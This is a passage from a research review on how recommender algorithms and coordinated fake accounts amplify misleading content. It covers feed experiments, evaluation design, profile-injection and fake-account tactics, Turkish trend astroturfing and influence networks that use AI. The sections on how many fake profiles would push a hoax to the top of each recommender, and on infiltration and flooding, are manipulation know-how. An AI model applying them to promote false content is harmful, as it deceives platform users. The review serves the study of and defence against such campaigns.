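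The algorithm also influences the chronological feed in this comparison, because people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, and those accounts then appear in the chronological one. If the ranked feed had earlier led people to follow angrier accounts, comparing the two feeds would understate the ranked feed's total effect.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that switched users between X's ranked "For you" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. The researchers could run it without X's cooperation because users in 2023 could choose either feed. That summer, they randomly assigned US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed before and 1,206 the chronological one,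 so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some of the participants.

| Posts shown | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes | 40 | 933 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
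| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The typical post in the ranked feed had 23 times as many likes as the typical post in the chronological one. This suggests strong popularity bias in a system that ranks by predicted reactions, although part of the gap arises because the newest posts have had little time to collect likes. The ranked feed can also include popular posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

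None of these rows measures misleading content. Fewer posts from news outlets could mean a drop in accurate news, false news or both, and an activist's post may be entirely true.

The effects on attitudes depended on the direction of the switch. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations, on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and dislike of the other party's supporters did not change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, even though the group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large.

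Gauthier and colleagues partly attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Participants who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Switching the algorithm off didn't undo this kind of change, because people kept following the same accounts. Follows that come from a platform's account suggestions would last in the same way.

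This also suggests another explanation for the 2020 results. Facebook's users had used a ranked feed for years, so removing it for three months may have been too late to undo its influence. The comparison has a weakness, because the study randomly assigned people's feeds but people had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the result, but the groups could still have differed in ways the survey didn't record.

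### Re-ranking in the browser

Experiments that compare whole feeds change many things at once. A browser extension can instead move one kind of post and leave the rest of the platform's ranking alone. As the feed loads, the extension scores each post for a property such as hostility and moves high-scoring posts up or down before the user sees them. Researchers can randomly assign users to the altered or original order without asking the platform.

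Gauthier and colleagues describe a recent study that moved posts on X up or down if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. This changed people's feelings towards the other party's supporters, which switching X's whole algorithm had not done. Milli and colleagues cite similar work by Piccardi and colleagues, in which moving hostile posts down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. That matters for whether platforms would accept such a change as a remedy.

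These trials measured hostility and political feelings. A similar trial for misleading content would have to label each post within moments of its appearance, which in practice means using source ratings, with the errors described earlier. It also could only rearrange posts the platform had already selected, so it would not show what would happen if popularity played no part in selecting them.

### Separating choice from recommendation on YouTube

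People can reach a misleading YouTube video through a recommendation, a search, a subscription or a link from another site. Milli and colleagues note that early writing often blamed recommendations for leading viewers to extreme channels, while later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and outside links. This suggests that viewers' own choices explain more of the viewing than the early accounts assumed. An extreme channel isn't necessarily misleading, so we can't assume the finding applies to misleading videos.

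Counterfactual bots can separate the effect of a person's choices from the effect of YouTube's recommendations. Two automated accounts first watch the same videos as a real person, in the same order, so that YouTube has the same history for both. One then keeps copying the person's choices, while the other follows a fixed rule, such as always watching the top recommendation. Suppose ten of the person's next 50 videos are misleading, compared with only four of the rule-following bot's. The person's choices would then have added six misleading videos to what the recommender alone would have supplied. If the bot's 50 videos had included 15 misleading ones, the person's choices would have reduced the number by five.

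This comparison isn't possible with ordinary test accounts because there are no real person's choices to compare with the recommendations. The method still counts some effects of past recommendations as the person's own choices. If a recommendation led someone to subscribe to a conspiracy channel last year, every video they now watch through that subscription is counted as their own decision. The method also doesn't show whether a recommendation was based on a video's popularity, the person's history or what similar viewers watched.

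### Does less exposure change what people believe?

A ranking can increase exposure to misleading posts without changing anyone's mind. The most direct test of whether exposure changes minds is an experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues with nearly 16,000 consenting Facebook and Instagram users, which the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu describes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months around the 2020 election, half of the users got feeds without posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed measurably on either platform, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

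The change was small in absolute terms. On Facebook it removed about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day for three months. Meta's emergency measures were already in place, so the control group was seeing less of this content than usual. Sources counted as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had flagged them at least twice. For COVID-19 vaccines, Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading material nobody had flagged had 46 times the total impact of the material that fact-checkers flagged.

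Exposure was also very uneven. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all the content from these sources. On average, those users received about 13 times as much of it as the others. This gap fits with differences in whom people follow, how their feeds are personalized and how much time they spend on the site. A recommender that showed everyone the same popular posts would not produce it. An average effect near zero could hide a real one among the heaviest consumers. The experiment found no effect in that group either, but those estimates were less precise.

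Observational work on beliefs is consistent with the experiment. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined repeated surveys with records of people's online activity during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study examined overall use and did not compare rankings.

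Exposure can do harm even when its average effect on belief is small. A false rumour about where to vote needs to fool only a few people on one day, and a survey weeks later might not detect it. Researchers can no longer repeat the removal experiment in its original form on Facebook in the United States, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking there in April 2025. UTS quotes the researchers who ran the experiment as expecting that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably".

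## Which evaluation designs reveal the effect, and which hide it?

A recommender can look harmless in one test and dangerous in another, even with the same users and data. Suppose a site has 100 users and many items, 100 of them false. Each user gets a list of ten items. System P gives everyone the same list, which contains one false item. System C personalises the lists and puts three false items in each, so that each false item appears in three lists.

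| Measure | System P | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation count (MC) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Misinformation ratio difference (MRD), if a fifth of every user's history is false | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Users who see at least one false item | 100 | 100 |
| Different false items shown | 1 | 100 |
| Users reached by each false item shown | 100 | 3 |
| Total false exposures | 100 | 300 |

P is worse by reach per item, but C is worse by total exposure. Reach per item depends on which items are averaged. If the average covers all 100 false items in stock, including those a system never shows, it is 1 for P and 3 for C, so C is worse by this measure too.

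P is the bigger problem if the danger is one rumour reaching everybody at once, while C is the bigger problem if every exposure does a little damage. P's errors are easier to correct, because one fact-check covers all 100 exposures, while C would need 34 fact-checks to cover as many. Reporting only one of these measures in effect leaves out one of the two harms.

### How many of the popular items are false

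A most-popular recommender gives nearly everyone the same ten items, so a test on 10,000 users still tests only about ten items. If 50 of a site's 1,000 items are false and no more popular than the rest, the top ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one false item and a 9% chance of containing two or more. MC could therefore be 0, 0.1 or 0.2 by chance, and the usual error bars would hardly show this, because they measure differences between users, whose lists are nearly identical. In the unaltered Twitter data from Fernández and colleagues, the most-popular top ten contained no false items while the top 20 was 9.8% false, a difference of about two items.

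Reporting the false share at several levels of popularity, such as the top 10, 100 and 1,000 items, and for several periods would help. Researchers with a single dataset can vary it by sampling. *Simulations for novel problems in recommendation* (Bellogín and Deldjoo, 2021) describes drawing 600 smaller datasets from an original and using regression to find which characteristics of the data affect a recommender's performance. The same method could relate MC to the false share among popular items, but it can't correct a bias in how the original data were collected, since every sample would have the same bias.

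Studies also need to define what they mean by a "misinformation ratio". Bellogín and Deldjoo describe the resampling in the Twitter study, which Bellogín co-wrote, as simulating a population where 20% of users share false items, but the algorithm they print makes 20% of each user's items false. If 100 users share ten items each and 20 of them share one false item apiece, 2% of all shares are false, compared with 20% under the printed algorithm.

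### Would an accurate item have done as well?

Suppose false items reach 10% of users when a site orders items at random and 20% when it ranks them by popularity. If accurate items also go from 10% to 20%, the ranking has favoured neither. If accurate items instead go from 10% to 30%, and the site has equal numbers of both, the false share of all exposure falls from 50% to 40%. A study that follows only false items, as Pathak and colleagues' did, would find the same doubling in both cases.

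The accurate items should resemble the false ones in whatever was already in place before the ranking acted and affected how widely they spread, such as topic, time of posting and the author's follower count. Matching on likes collected later is riskier. A popularity ranking responds to likes but also partly produces them, so matching on them can remove the effect under study.

Li and Gao matched posts on total engagement when they compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility ones. This suited their question of whether the two kinds attract a different mix of replies, likes and reposts, but it can't show whether low-credibility posts attract more engagement overall. In a wider, unmatched set of 18,884 original posts from the same election data, low-credibility posts averaged a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones. Established outlets may have had more followers,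 so this difference doesn't show that X limited the reach of low-credibility posts.

Researchers testing a ranking change can use a placebo rule as a second control. Li and Gao proposed a rule that lowers the score of posts with few predicted replies and quotes. To check whether replies and quotes were what mattered, they also tested a rule of the same form based on predicted likes and reposts. This placebo narrowed the exposure gap between low- and high-credibility posts by 12.1 units less than the proposed rule, which narrowed it by 37.8. If both figures are on the same scale, the placebo achieved about two-thirds of the reduction. Much of the benefit would then come from demoting posts with little predicted engagement of any kind, although the two rules demoted different types of post.

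### Equal numbers of seed users

Simulations of spread often start with very different numbers of seed users, such as the 417 and 188 in Pathak and colleagues' PolitiFact data. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 people, a popularity-based recommender might give a false story 400 seeds, and the story ends up with 520 sharers. A personalised recommender might give another false story 50 seeds, which grow to 110 sharers.

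| Measure | Popularity-based | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Final sharers | 520 | 110 |
| Sharers beyond the seeds | 120 | 60 |
| Share of the remaining users reached | 20% | 6% |
| Extra sharers per seed | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The popularity-based recommender looks worse in every row except the last, where the personalised one looks four times as bad. This reversal is partly due to crowding, since 400 seeds have fewer new people to reach and often reach the same ones.

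A cleaner comparison would rerun the simulation from 50 of the popularity-based recommender's 400 seeds, chosen at random. If the story still spreads further than it does from the personalised recommender's 50 seeds, the popularity-based recommender is reaching people who are better placed to spread it. A third run from 50 people chosen at random from all users would show whether either recommender's choice of people matters.

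Equalizing the seeds can also hide the effect. A popularity-based recommender mainly gives one story to a great many people, and equalizing the seeds removes that. If only three of P's 100 recipients could start its false item, P would look much like C. Researchers therefore need the run with the actual seeds to measure the total effect, and the run with equal seeds to measure how much of it comes from position.

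### Choosing a baseline

The measured effect of a recommender depends on the baseline. If 10% of a recommended list is misleading, that is double the rate expected from random choice when 5% of all items are misleading. It is 25% higher than the rate in the user's chronological feed if that feed would have been 8% misleading, and half the rate among the user's past shares if 20% of those were misleading.

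The choice of baseline can change how we interpret some published results. Pathak and colleagues found that lists from collaborative filtering contained more misinformation than most-popular lists, but about as much as random lists. However, random selection from their PolitiFact data is a strange baseline, because fact-checkers had picked the stories and 59% of them were fake.

A baseline can also represent what people would choose without a recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its simulations of shopping and music listening. Of the items a person considers, 40% are the most popular overall, 40% are ones that person has often chosen before, and 20% are random unfamiliar ones. This is more realistic than random choice, but it already includes popularity, so comparing a most-popular recommender with it would measure only what the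 recommender adds to people's existing tendency to choose popular things.

Simulated chronological feeds need a similar check. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) counts a user as following a prominent account only if the user retweeted it in the previous month. Someone who reads 50 such accounts but retweets five would see only those five in the simulated feed. Switching to this feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although engagement rose in a third of the runs. The accounts people read without retweeting could easily differ in reliability from the ones they retweet, so this definition would matter a great deal in a study of misleading content.

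Audits with automated accounts need control accounts, because feeds change even without the behavior being tested. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, two accounts that behaved identically received videos whose hashtags overlapped by only 10% on average. Between the first and last 125 recommended videos, play counts fell by 64% for accounts that liked videos on preset topics or by preset creators, and by 66% for control accounts, which only watched. Without the control accounts, the 64% drop would look like TikTok moving users from popular videos to niche ones in response to their likes.

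Comparing two feeds on the same account avoids differences between accounts, but the comparison can mislead if using one feed changes the other. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) assumes that it does not. In that audit, the algorithm appeared to reduce left-leaning content by 21.7% on the first day but by 6.2% over the first week, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The feeds may have influenced each other, or the algorithm may have been adjusting to new accounts. Either way, a one-day audit and a one-week audit would have reached different conclusions.

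### One round or many

A test that uses only one set of recommendation lists can rank two recommenders in the wrong order. Suppose 10% of the items in one recommender's first lists are misleading, and each round of clicks and retraining raises that share by a twentieth of its current value. Another recommender starts at 20%, and its share falls by a twentieth each round. In a test of the first lists, the first recommender has half the misleading share of the second, but the two are level after about seven rounds. After 20 rounds, the first is at 27% and the second at 7%.

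To detect this effect, an evaluation must feed users' reactions back into the recommender. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models and retrains the recommender on their choices after every cycle.

Even a simulation with many rounds can hide a recommender's effect if researchers compare only the final results. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm, retraining the recommenders at regular intervals and varying how often people followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. When the researchers held that rate constant and tracked the same people over time, variety fell with every recommender in both datasets. Following recommendations more often could leave people with more varied purchases or listening at the end of the simulation,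 but it didn't stop the decline. Comparing only the final results could therefore wrongly suggest that recommenders broaden people's choices. The study doesn't cover misinformation, but a comparison of final MC values could mislead in the same way.

Bellogín and Deldjoo suggest resampled data should keep interactions in an order compatible with the original. Otherwise, a recommender could learn from shares that hadn't happened yet, and a false story could count as popular before it had spread.

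With every extra round, the results also depend more on the assumed behaviour of the simulated users, so the simulator needs testing. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) recommends comparing simulated behaviour with real logs, and calibrating it against human judgments or effects measured in live experiments. It also warns that a simulator can help improve a recommender and still misrepresent real users.

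Li and Gao did more than most to check their simulation against real data. Among labelled posts, low-credibility ones received 22.1% of the simulated exposure and 20.6% of the real impressions. This comparison is a better test than the match in reply counts, because they had used reply counts to calibrate the simulator. But agreement under X's existing formula doesn't show that the simulator would be accurate under a different one. They also kept the ranking model and the users fixed, so their results describe the immediate effect of a new formula, not what happens once the model learns from people's responses.

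### Fixed or changing connections

Suppose one recommender shows a false item to 100 users. Another recommends accounts, and five of the 100 users follow an account that posts two false items a week. If those five see every post, that adds ten false exposures a week. The account recommender matches the first recommender's 100 exposures after ten weeks and reaches 520 after a year. It would cause none in a simulation with fixed connections, because users couldn't follow new accounts.

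Pathak and colleagues kept the follower network fixed, as did Jakobsen and colleagues, who list the lack of new follows and unfollows as a limitation. A fixed network is reasonable for studying how far one story travels in a few days. Over months, it leaves out changes in whom people follow, which are the main way account suggestions have an effect. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that this omission matters, since participants kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

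A simulation that lets connections change needs a rule for dropping them as well as adding them. Tommasel and Menczer's simulated users dropped their oldest connection whenever they accepted a new one. If people instead drop accounts that turn out to be unreliable, the 520 exposures could shrink to a few dozen. Running the simulation with connections frozen, and then with two or three dropping rules, would show how much the result depends on the rule.

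### Relevance as a second outcome

A recommender could achieve an MC of zero by showing everyone accurate items that nobody wants. Low misinformation is therefore an achievement only if people still get something they want, and neither Fernández and colleagues nor Jakobsen and colleagues measured whether they did.

Evaluations usually measure relevance by whether a recommender predicts held-back items, which the user shared but the recommender was not shown. When many of those items are false, this measure penalises a recommender for avoiding them. In Pathak and colleagues' PolitiFact data, 56% of shares were of fake articles. If the held-back shares had a similar proportion, a recommender that never listed a fake article could predict at most 44% of them. A fairer test would also report how well the recommender predicts the held-back items that are accurate.

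That still doesn't show how people who like false stories would react to losing them. Pathak and colleagues point out this problem with Rec4Mit, a recommender that uses a classifier to suggest only true news. Its developers tested it on users who had interacted with real news, so the test couldn't show whether other users would be satisfied. Researchers can also ask people directly. Milli and colleagues did this with Twitter users, who did not particularly want the political posts that the engagement ranking chose for them. Fernández and colleagues suggest that satisfaction may be the wrong target, because correcting a false belief can cause some discomfort.

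### What to report

Studies sometimes use the same name for different measures. Jakobsen and colleagues define MC as a count but report values from 10.6 to 13.6 for lists of only ten items, so the values may be percentages. Their MRD compares recommendations with all content instead of with each user's history, and subtracts in the opposite direction from Fernández and colleagues' version. The most-popular recommender therefore scores +0.058 in one study and −0.864 in the other, although both scores mean that it increased misinformation.

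The choice of measure can also affect how large an effect looks. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* compared accounts in different countries. When similarity was measured as the proportion of hashtags that two videos share, feeds from different countries were roughly a tenth as similar to each other as US feeds were. When one matching hashtag was enough, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80 to 90% within the US.

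Researchers spent about nine person-months repeating those earlier TikTok audits. One team had published incomplete code, and another had linked to a repository that no longer worked. Without a record of the videos shown to the earlier accounts, nobody could tell whether TikTok's algorithm had changed or only its content. The researchers also asked TikTok for its data on their accounts. The viewing history matched almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing, so the recommender may never have received them. An audit should therefore report both the actions its accounts performed and the actions the platform recorded.

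For simulations, Bellogín and Deldjoo ask for the code, the random seeds (the numbers that make a random run repeatable), the sampled data and every technical decision. They add that the field still has no agreed definition of a "realistic" simulation. The table lists the minimum each design would need to report for its results to be comparable with those of other studies.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can't detect | Minimum reporting |
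|---|---|---|---|
| Offline list test | Differences in the misleading share of lists for the same users | What people do with the lists | False share among popular items; rules for sampling and merging items; formula for each measure; accuracy |
| Simulated spread from one set of lists | How far items travel from the people who get them | Feedback and lasting new connections | Seeds per item; items never listed; reach per item and total exposure; the same results for accurate items; a run with equal seeds |
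| Repeated simulation with retraining | Lock-in and gradual drift | Anything the behaviour rules leave out | Results for every round; behaviour rules; any head start for false items; number of runs; comparison with real data |
| Simulation with changing connections | Lasting effects of account suggestions | Whether real people follow and unfollow in the same way | Rules for adding and dropping connections; results with connections frozen |
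| Views or reactions per follower on a live platform | Extra reach from the platform and its users together | Which signal or route produced the reach | How accounts were chosen; results by account size; labelling rule; period |
| Automated test accounts | How a platform responds to known behaviour | What typical users see | Control accounts; dates and length; every item shown; actions the platform recorded |
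| Random assignment of users to rankings | The net effect of a whole ranking on those users | Platform-wide feedback, or the effect of one signal | Exact baseline; ranking changes during the study; amount as well as share of misleading content |
| Re-ranking in the browser | The effect of moving one kind of post | How the platform selected the posts in the first place | Labelling rule and error rate; how far posts moved; effects on use and satisfaction |

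## How do people deliberately use popularity signals and network position to promote misleading content?

A popularity-based recommender counts every share, including those from fake accounts. A network-based recommender treats every follow as a sign of shared taste, whatever the followed account's purpose. Someone who controls many accounts can therefore create either signal. The accounts can all react to the same item to raise its count, or they can attract real followers, who will then see what the accounts post. Researchers call fake or coordinated reactions inauthentic engagement.

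A few fake reactions can be enough to push a misleading article to the top and keep it there, because early leads tend to last. In the two-article example, suppose the misleading article has a click rate of 5% and the other has 6%. The misleading article would lead after the even trial about 22% of the time. With 20 fake clicks during the trial, it would lead about 98% of the time, and the ranking would then help it stay on top. Fake clicks would help an accurate article just as much, so they favour misleading articles overall only if the people promoting those articles use them more.

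### How many fake profiles does it take?

Snellen's *Investigating the Effect of Recommender System Algorithms on the Amplification of Disinformation* (2022) describes an attack called profile injection, in which someone adds fake users to a recommender's data. The fake users' recorded tastes can move an item up or down other people's recommendation lists.

The number of fake profiles needed depends on the algorithm. Suppose a new hoax, "Bank collapse", appears on the invented news site and no real user has shared it. The table shows how many fake profiles would put it at the top of Ana's list. For the two collaborative filtering methods, the fake profiles have also shared Ana's two articles, so they resemble her.

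| Recommender | Fake profiles needed |
|---|---|
| Most popular | 5 |
| User-based, three nearest neighbours | 2 |
| Item-based | 1 |
| Content-based | No number would work |
| Network-based, showing what followed accounts share | 1, but only if Ana follows it |

The item-based recommender is the easiest to manipulate here because it divides by audience size, so an article whose only sharer resembles Ana looks like a perfect match. The attack is harder on a larger site. If each real user were replaced by 100 identical users, the hoax would need 51 fake profiles under the item-based recommender and 401 under the most-popular one. For a user-based recommender, the number depends more on how many neighbours it uses than on the size of the site. With ten neighbours, ten fake profiles would fill all the places if they resembled Ana more closely than any real user did.

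Manipulating the most-popular recommender takes the most fake profiles, but the recommender then shows the hoax to everybody. Two fake profiles are enough to manipulate the user-based recommender, but they put the hoax at the top only for Ana and Ben. Fake sharing has no effect on a content-based recommender, although someone could still write a hoax to resemble articles that people like.

Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey as evidence that even a small amount of false data can significantly change what a recommender suggests. They don't say how small, and the toy example suggests that the amount would vary by algorithm and site.

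Snellen doubts that profile injection, which adds fake users to the data, is the right model for disinformation. The thesis adds fake items instead, because Snellen thinks disinformation normally enters a platform as a new item that existing users then rate. This approach fits a hoax that real people pass on better than it fits organised campaigns, which often create accounts as well as content.

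### Fake accounts in a simulated social network

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulates such campaigns with a model called SimSoM. The model contains 10,006 ordinary accounts that each follow about 180 others on average, with follow links derived from Twitter data for June 2017. The researchers added roughly 500 fake accounts, based on a rough estimate of how common bots were on Twitter.

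Every message has a quality and an appeal between 0 and 1. Messages from ordinary accounts have an average quality of 0.9 but an average appeal of only 0.17, and the two are unrelated. Messages from fake accounts always have a quality of 0. At each step, an account either posts something new or reshares one of the 15 latest messages in its feed, with equal probability. Its chance of picking a given message is proportional to

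appeal × engagement × recency

where engagement is the number of times the accounts it follows have shared the message. The formula therefore combines a popularity signal with a network signal, since only shares by followed accounts count.

The fake accounts can use three tactics:

- Infiltration means getting ordinary users to follow them. The model sets the probability γ that each ordinary user follows each fake account.
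- Flooding means sharing a message θ times, so that it seems to have more engagement.
- Deception means making messages more appealing. With probability φ, a fake account's message has the maximum appeal of 1.

Suppose a feed contains an accurate message that three friends have shared and a false one that a single fake account has shared. Both are equally recent and have an appeal of 0.2, so the user is three times as likely to reshare the accurate message. If the fake account floods the feed with 64 shares, the user becomes 21 times as likely to reshare the false message as the accurate one. If the account instead uses deception to raise the false message's appeal to 1, the user is only 1.7 times as likely to reshare it as the accurate one.

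The researchers ran the model until the average quality of messages in ordinary users' feeds settled, then compared that average with the one from a run without fake accounts.

| Tactic | Chance that a user follows each fake account | Average quality, as a share of quality without fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | Under 50% |
| Maximum flooding | 1% | Under 70% |
| Maximum deception | 1% | About 70% |
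| Flooding and deception | 1% | Under 70% |
| Infiltration with either flooding or deception | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 10% | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic. They also say their results suggest that novelty may not be the main reason false news goes viral, contrary to what Vosoughi and colleagues suggested, because inflated engagement can lower quality just as much.

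The comparison between tactics isn't quite even, though. A 10% chance of following each of 500 fake accounts means a typical user follows 50 of them, more than a fifth of all the accounts in that user's feed. Few real campaigns could have managed that. At the 1% level used to test flooding and deception, a typical user follows five. The model does clearly show that the other tactics depend on infiltration, since a fake account that nobody follows reaches no one, however much it posts.

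Surprisingly, average quality fell less when the fake accounts concentrated on getting followed by users with large followings than when they attracted followers at random. The low-quality messages ended up in the same few feeds, where they competed with each other, and most other users saw few of them. Concentrating on one political side, or on people who already shared a lot of misinformation, also did less damage on average. But a campaign may want to reach only one side, and an average over the whole network doesn't measure how well it does that.

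SimSoM leaves out posts recommended from outside a user's network, which now make up much of what many feeds show. It also assumes that each exposure has the same chance of leading to a share, so researchers can't use it to test whether fake accounts gain when they make it look as if several people in a user's network have shared the same post.

### Fake trends in Turkey

Trending lists are an obvious target because they show one popularity ranking to a whole country. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019, later updated) documented very large-scale manipulation of Twitter's trends. (Astroturfing means faking a grassroots movement.) Groups of accounts under common control posted the same keyword at about the same time, then deleted the posts almost immediately, even before the keyword reached the trends list. Some of the accounts were fake, and others were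 real people's accounts that the attackers had taken over.

The researchers examined 2,010 Turkish trends by hand, one chosen at random per day, and found 182 that began with such an attack. They trained a classifier on these to search for more, and in total found over 19,000 fake trends promoted by more than 108,000 accounts. The attacks began in 2015 and accounted for at least 47% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten global trends.

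These figures measure places on the list, not views or changes of opinion. Manipulation put the following three cases in front of the public, but how far each one spread depended on real users. One attack promoted a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. Popular users took it up, and their posts drew wider attention. Another promoted a slogan meaning "Syrians get out!", which spread to the wider public and caused a controversy. A third advertised a café, and only the attackers' accounts ever used the hashtag.

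The trends misled people through their apparent popularity. Their content was not necessarily false, since an advertisement or a campaign slogan can be sincere. A study that labelled only the content would miss this kind of deception.

### A network for hire in 2026

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a recent campaign that combined popularity signals with network position. A network based in Israel, which Meta believes worked for several paying clients, ran Instagram accounts and Facebook Pages that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the network's posts so that they would look popular and reach more people. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the network created brands that criticised candidates and spread claims about the "Islamization" of France.

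The table compares this network with five others in the same report. Meta removes such networks for coordinating through false identities, whatever they post, so the removals don't show that all the content was false.

| Origin and main targets | Accounts and Pages removed | Followers of Pages | Followers of Instagram accounts | Spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; France, the UK and six other countries | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
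| France and Spain; France and several African countries | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 | 77,200 | None reported |
| Iran; United States | 35 | None reported | 79,400 | None reported |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; United States and Europe | 88 | None reported | 500 | None reported |
| Russia; France and other Western countries | 24 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

A network with more accounts doesn't necessarily have a larger audience. The second network had 38 accounts and Pages and about 190,000 followers, while the fifth had more than twice as many accounts but only 500 followers. The Russian network spent at least $16 on ads per follower.

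Follower counts are also a weak measure of reach, because they can include other fake accounts and many real followers never see a given post. Meta would know how many views the Israeli network's posts got and whether the AI-written comments increased them, but it published neither.

### What AI has changed so far

Fake accounts were already using AI-generated material before the 2024 US election. Menczer's *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, published in the run-up to that election, describes 1,420 Twitter accounts with AI-generated faces and a separate network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to promote fake news sites and cryptocurrency scams.

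By 2026, influence networks normally used generative AI. Meta found it in every network described in its August report, which it calls a meaningful change from a year earlier. Some networks used it to give an invented person a profile photo, a biography and matching videos. The Israeli network also used AI to produce engagement through automated comments, in addition to content.

Using AI to write posts doesn't seem to be enough to make them spread. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), some posts from one batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably explains much of the difference. This agrees with SimSoM, where making content more appealing did less damage than gaining followers. If OpenAI's explanation is right, AI would matter most where it helps fake accounts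 attract real followers, but there is much less evidence about that than about how much content those accounts produce.

The larger fears concern AI agents that could plan and run campaigns themselves, adapting to the responses they get. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* warns of coordinated groups of such agents and contrasts them with earlier botnets, which were run manually and had limited reach. This is still largely a forecast. Meta, whose report covers only networks it caught, writes that it has not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale. It says it caught those networks through their behaviour and technical traces, which AI-written text doesn't hide.

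### Many campaigns reach hardly anyone

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who produced posts and cartoons for fake accounts on X. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked it to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and no prominent real account picked up the data-theft claim. In the SimSoM model, this corresponds to an infiltration parameter (γ) close to zero.

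Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" campaign by Chinese law enforcement against critics. That phrase describes the work put into the campaign, not how many people saw the results, and the two can differ widely.

Even the best-known foreign campaign reached a narrow audience. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* reports that 1% of users saw 70% of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter around the 2016 US election, and that field experiments have found modest changes in attitudes, if any. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) argues that a focus on foreign manipulation online may be misplaced, because its success seems to depend on existing political conditions and because domestic partisans often amplify the same stories.

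Ordinary users and prominent accounts spread much of the misleading content. Bots did not explain why false news spread further than true news in Vosoughi and colleagues' data, and Efstratiou and colleagues linked extra visibility to genuine attention from Elon Musk.

This evidence is not enough to dismiss fake accounts, for two reasons. First, Truong and colleagues point out that studies can underestimate the effect of bots if they remove only the cascades that bots started, because bots may also have boosted a story partway through a cascade that someone else started. Second, counting reactions to a campaign's own posts can miss its effect on popularity rankings. In Turkey, the attackers' posts disappeared almost at once and needed no likes, yet they put a slogan on a list where real users found it.

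The companies' reports are also biased, because they cover only the campaigns that somebody detected, and both companies have an interest in showing that they stopped campaigns early. Independent researchers would need view counts for the removed accounts to check the companies' claims.

### What removing fake accounts achieves

Platforms mostly respond by finding and removing fake accounts. In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the fake share of daily users rose from about 4% to 5%. Removals can rise because detection improved or because people created more fake accounts, so the fake share of users is the better measure. It still measures harm poorly, because it counts a fake account that no real person follows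 the same as one with 50,000 followers.

Removal has some measurable effect on individual campaigns. Meta's systems usually block ads from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, before anyone sees them. The campaign stopped for more than a month in early 2026, then returned in March and began targeting Hungary ahead of the country's election. The organisations behind it also set up smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta concludes that disrupting such operations tends to displace them and rarely ends them.

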